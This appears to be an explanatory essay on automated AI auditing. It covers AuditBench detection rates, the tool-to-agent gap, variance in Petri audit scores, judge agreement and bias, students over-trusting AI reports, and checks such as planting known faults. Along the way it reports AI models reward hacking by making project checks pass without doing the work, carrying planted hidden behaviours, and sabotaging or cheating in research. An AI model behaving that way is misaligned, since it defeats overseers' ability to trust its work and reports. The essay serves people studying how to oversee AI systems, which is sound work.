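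Repeating an audit also helps less than you would expect from the average detection rate. With plain chat, the auditor found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, compared with one in 16 for opposition to AI regulation. Those rates average 50%, and if each run had that chance of finding either behaviour, five runs would all miss it only 3% of the time. At the actual rate of one in 16, five runs would all miss the opposition to AI regulation 72% of the time.

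The success rates are also generous because a run with one correct guess and nine wrong ones counts as a success. In a real audit, nobody knows the answer beforehand, so the airline's auditor would have to test all ten guesses. Every target had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show what the AI auditor would report about a model with nothing to find. An auditor more capable than Haiku 4.5 might do better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that such auditors may need less help with their tools.

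### Why good evidence may not lead to the right guess

Several tools produced useful evidence that the AI auditor failed to turn into a correct guess. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Sometimes the auditor hardly used the tool. One of the extra ways of prompting went unused in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When the auditor had to write the prompts itself, it succeeded in only about 15% of runs on the document-trained behaviours that the helper version of this tool reliably revealed.

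A tool can also distract the auditor. When it had summaries of Petri transcripts, the auditor sent the target about a third as many messages as it did with plain chat. In half of those runs, it used the messages to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. The summaries helped with one behaviour, agreeing with users who are wrong, which the auditor found in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But it found the animal welfare behaviour in 37 runs instead of 60. With the tool that pushed targets towards honesty, the targets often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the auditor went off to investigate them.

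In other runs, the auditor had the right evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One planted behaviour was cheating on impossible programming tasks by writing code that only produces the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions. The auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never tested for the cheating. Another model became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the auditor called it sycophancy.

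Such clues look more useful to someone who already knows the answer. To judge the tools separately, the researchers asked a model that knew the planted behaviour whether the tools' output pointed towards it. An auditor has a much harder task, because they must choose among hundreds of possible faults. A company that uses examples of what its auditing tool "revealed" to sell it should also report how often people or models who didn't know the answer reached it.

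### One target, many scores

AuditBench measures whether an auditor can name a fault. Developers also choose a behaviour in advance and use AI auditors to measure how strongly a model shows it. The result can depend on what the auditor read beforehand.

In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test AI models as coding agents. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 each audited two targets, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The researchers measured three behaviours: carrying out harmful instructions hidden in ordinary work, endorsing a faulty code change under pressure, and reward hacking, which here meant making a project's checks pass without doing the work.

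In one condition, the auditor received no extra material. In another, it could browse the code of a real software project for inspiration. Earlier research had found that this makes tests more realistic. In a third, it could read records of the target's past behaviour on a related benchmark and the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark. Most combinations had 20 runs, and three judge models scored every transcript from 1 to 10. The table shows the average scores for reward hacking.

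| Auditor and target | Nothing extra | Real code | Past behaviour and abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok auditing DeepSeek | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok auditing Grok | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

In the last column, auditors did better with records of the target's past behaviour, apparently mostly because they had learned how to design better tests. They seem to have learned much less about these particular targets. Slater and colleagues gave auditors only the abstract, which explains how to give a model tasks that it can pass only by cheating, and saw most of the same increase without any records. When the researchers used another team's scenarios for the same behaviour, the records made no difference.

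Real code lowered the scores in the two pairs where Grok was the auditor. The other two pairs already scored close to the minimum, so their scores could hardly fall. With the other team's scenarios and a library of codebases, scores fell in three of the four pairs. Slater and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The code may have tied the auditor to a scenario poorly suited to cheating, in which case the lower score hides a real fault. Or the targets may cheat less when the work looks real, in which case the higher score without the code exaggerated the problem. The judges rated Grok's scenarios as more realistic with the code, but this fits both explanations.

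Anthropic had a similar problem when it made Petri's scenarios more realistic. Several targets then took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, but researchers found from the transcripts that some had missed the opportunity to misbehave because it now came later and among more ordinary material.

For the other two behaviours, neither resource had a consistent effect. The results for harmful instructions cover only two pairs, because safeguards blocked GPT-5.6 Sol from acting as the auditor unless it had the real code. An auditor's own safety training can therefore limit what it tests.

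### What a score measures

Grok 4.5's reward-hacking score ranged from 1.3 to 9.1 across the table, although the model was the same throughout. A target's behaviour depends on the input and the context, both of which the AI auditor chooses, so different auditors can get different scores from the same target.

Suppose the airline's assistant promises a forbidden refund to 20% of distressed customers and 1% of calm ones. One AI auditor plays distressed customers in 80% of its conversations, and another does so in 10%:

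- First auditor: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 1% = 16.2%
- Second auditor: 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.9%

Each auditor's result is correct for the customers that auditor played, but neither predicts the rate among the airline's real customers. The first auditor is still the better choice for someone who wants to find faults.

Comparing two targets under the same auditor avoids only part of the problem. In Slater and colleagues' sycophancy tests, GPT-5.6 Sol gave DeepSeek a worse average than Grok with nothing extra (5.7 against 3.4) but a better one with real code (4.1 against 5.0). The second gap could easily be chance with 20 runs each, but the first was large, so a buyer choosing between the two models would have received different advice depending on the setup. Rankings are probably steadier when they average many kinds of scenario, which may be why Petri's ranking of models agreed so closely with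 Sheahan and Carroll's ranking from public conversations.

An auditor that adapts to its target also gives each version a different test. If the airline's old assistant refuses a request and the new one hesitates, the AI auditor will follow up differently with each, and the two conversations will soon have little in common. To find out what an update changed, the airline can replay the conversations from one audit with both versions.

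### When judges agree

The score also depends on the judge. Slater and colleagues measured agreement between their three judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It ranged from 0.63 to 0.75 across the three behaviours. Two judges, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, ranked the transcripts almost identically, with correlations of about 0.9, while the third, MiniMax M2.5, agreed with them less.

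Some disagreement is noise. When Anthropic had the same judge score the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Averaging several judges reduces this noise but doesn't correct mistakes they share. If three judges each independently miss 20% of forbidden promises, all three will miss a given promise only 0.8% of the time. But if they all miss promises worded as apologies, and a fifth of the promises are worded that way, adding judges will not help.

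Judges may also favour models made by the same company. In Anthropic's comparison of five judges, GPT-5 gave three OpenAI models better scores than the other judges did, but its scores for other companies' models mostly matched theirs. This suggests bias, although the comparison included no human verdicts to show which judges were right. Slater and colleagues had no human judges either, so their agreement figures measure how consistent the scores are but not how accurate.

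### People who read the AI's report

The airline's auditor could correct for such weaknesses if she examined the AI's verdicts critically. The best evidence of what people do with such verdicts is *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), in which 71 students looked for failures in a shopping assistant for 12 minutes without AI help and 12 minutes with it. One AI agent suggested messages to send, another flagged possible failures, and a third drafted the report.

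With help, the students' average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and they tried a wider range of approaches. The messages they wrote themselves also succeeded more often than those they had written without help, perhaps because they had learned from the suggestions. But some said the suggestions had narrowed their thinking. The students also decided what counted as a success, and the AI's verdicts may have made them more willing to see a failure.

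The AI flagged a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, and the student recorded the same kind of failure in 264 of those (96%). Students submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports without changing a word, and one admitted, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". They did not accept everything, since they counted only 51 of the 310 attempts as successful. But this also means that many reports could carry the AI's failure label even though the student didn't think the attempt had succeeded.

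Park and colleagues had no independent verdicts to show how often the AI was right, so the students' agreement with it may have been reasonable. Some students, though, complained that the AI flagged harmless replies. Most of the students were new to this work and had little time, so professional auditors might edit more. The experiment still shows that a human signature on a report is weak evidence that a person checked it.

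The reader of such a report has to estimate how the target behaves, what the auditor would have tried, and what the judge would have noticed. Four practitioners whom Park and colleagues interviewed had reached much the same view, and one described the job as managing "the red teaming agents". They wanted to know when the AI auditor's methods were last updated, what it had covered, and whether they could repeat a successful attack after a repair.

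### Checks on the auditor and the judge

Planting known cases in the transcripts tests the judge. Suppose the airline's auditor adds 200 replies with forbidden promises and 200 without, and the judge flags 180 of the first group and four of the second. It catches 90% of real failures and raises false alarms on 2% of good replies. If it then flags 3% of 5,000 audit conversations, the true rate p satisfies

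3% = 90% × p + 2% × (1 − p), which gives p ≈ 1.1%

About two thirds of the flags are therefore false alarms. But four false alarms in 200 are consistent with an actual false-alarm rate between about 0.5% and 5%. If the rate is 3%, the judge would have flagged 3% of the conversations even if the assistant had never made a forbidden promise.

The calculation can't settle the matter, but the auditor can by reading the 150 conversations the judge flagged, which takes a day or two. She should also read a random sample of the conversations the judge passed. If she finds no forbidden promise in 300 of them, she can be 95% confident that at most 1% of the passed conversations contain one. Anthropic likewise recommends that people read a representative sample of Petri's transcripts when they explore a new behaviour.

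To test the AI auditor, the airline can plant a fault in a copy of the assistant, such as an extra instruction to be generous to anyone who mentions a funeral, then run the same audit on the copy and the original. If the AI auditor misses the planted fault, its failure to report a fault in the original is only weak evidence that there is none. If it reports an equally serious fault in both, the human auditor should check whether the original really has it. A fault that comes from an instruction may be easier to find than one from training, so passing this test is only a minimum requirement.

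Changing the auditor shows how much a result depends on which auditor was used. Slater and colleagues advise researchers to try several auditor models in a pilot before they rely on any score. *Petri 2.0* used two auditors and three judges from different companies for a similar reason. If the airline's assistant appears safe in one auditor's tests and unsafe in another's, the second auditor's transcripts show what the first never tried.

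*Automating ML for Science* (2026), a study of AI agents that do machine-learning research, combines several of these checks. An AI auditor looked for signs that the agents had cheated. Because this auditor came from the same model family as two of the agents, the researchers also gave 40 of the records to auditors from three families. The auditors found nothing wrong in any of their 120 verdicts. An auditor that never finds anything would give the same verdicts, so the researchers also tested the auditors on five records known to contain cheating. People then read 15 of the audit reports from the main experiments and agreed with every verdict, although with a sample that small, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 18%.

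Direct comparisons of human and AI auditors are rare. In one, *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that the best AI models probably identified more of the problems in research records than people did, although the people could also read AI-written audits and the difference was statistically uncertain. The result may not carry over to probing a live assistant, which is a different task from examining records of finished research. The human teams that searched for a hidden objective cannot be compared directly with the AI auditor in AuditBench, because they had a different target and different access.

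The airline could run a small comparison of its own. A person and an AI auditor would each examine the copy with the planted fault, at the same cost, and write a report. Colleagues who had seen neither the copy nor its instructions would each read one report and forecast how the copy would answer 50 new messages, half of them about funerals. Their Brier scores would show which report gave its readers the better mental model. If one auditor correctly wrote that the assistant was "too generous" and the other explained when it was too generous, the second report could still lead to better forecasts.
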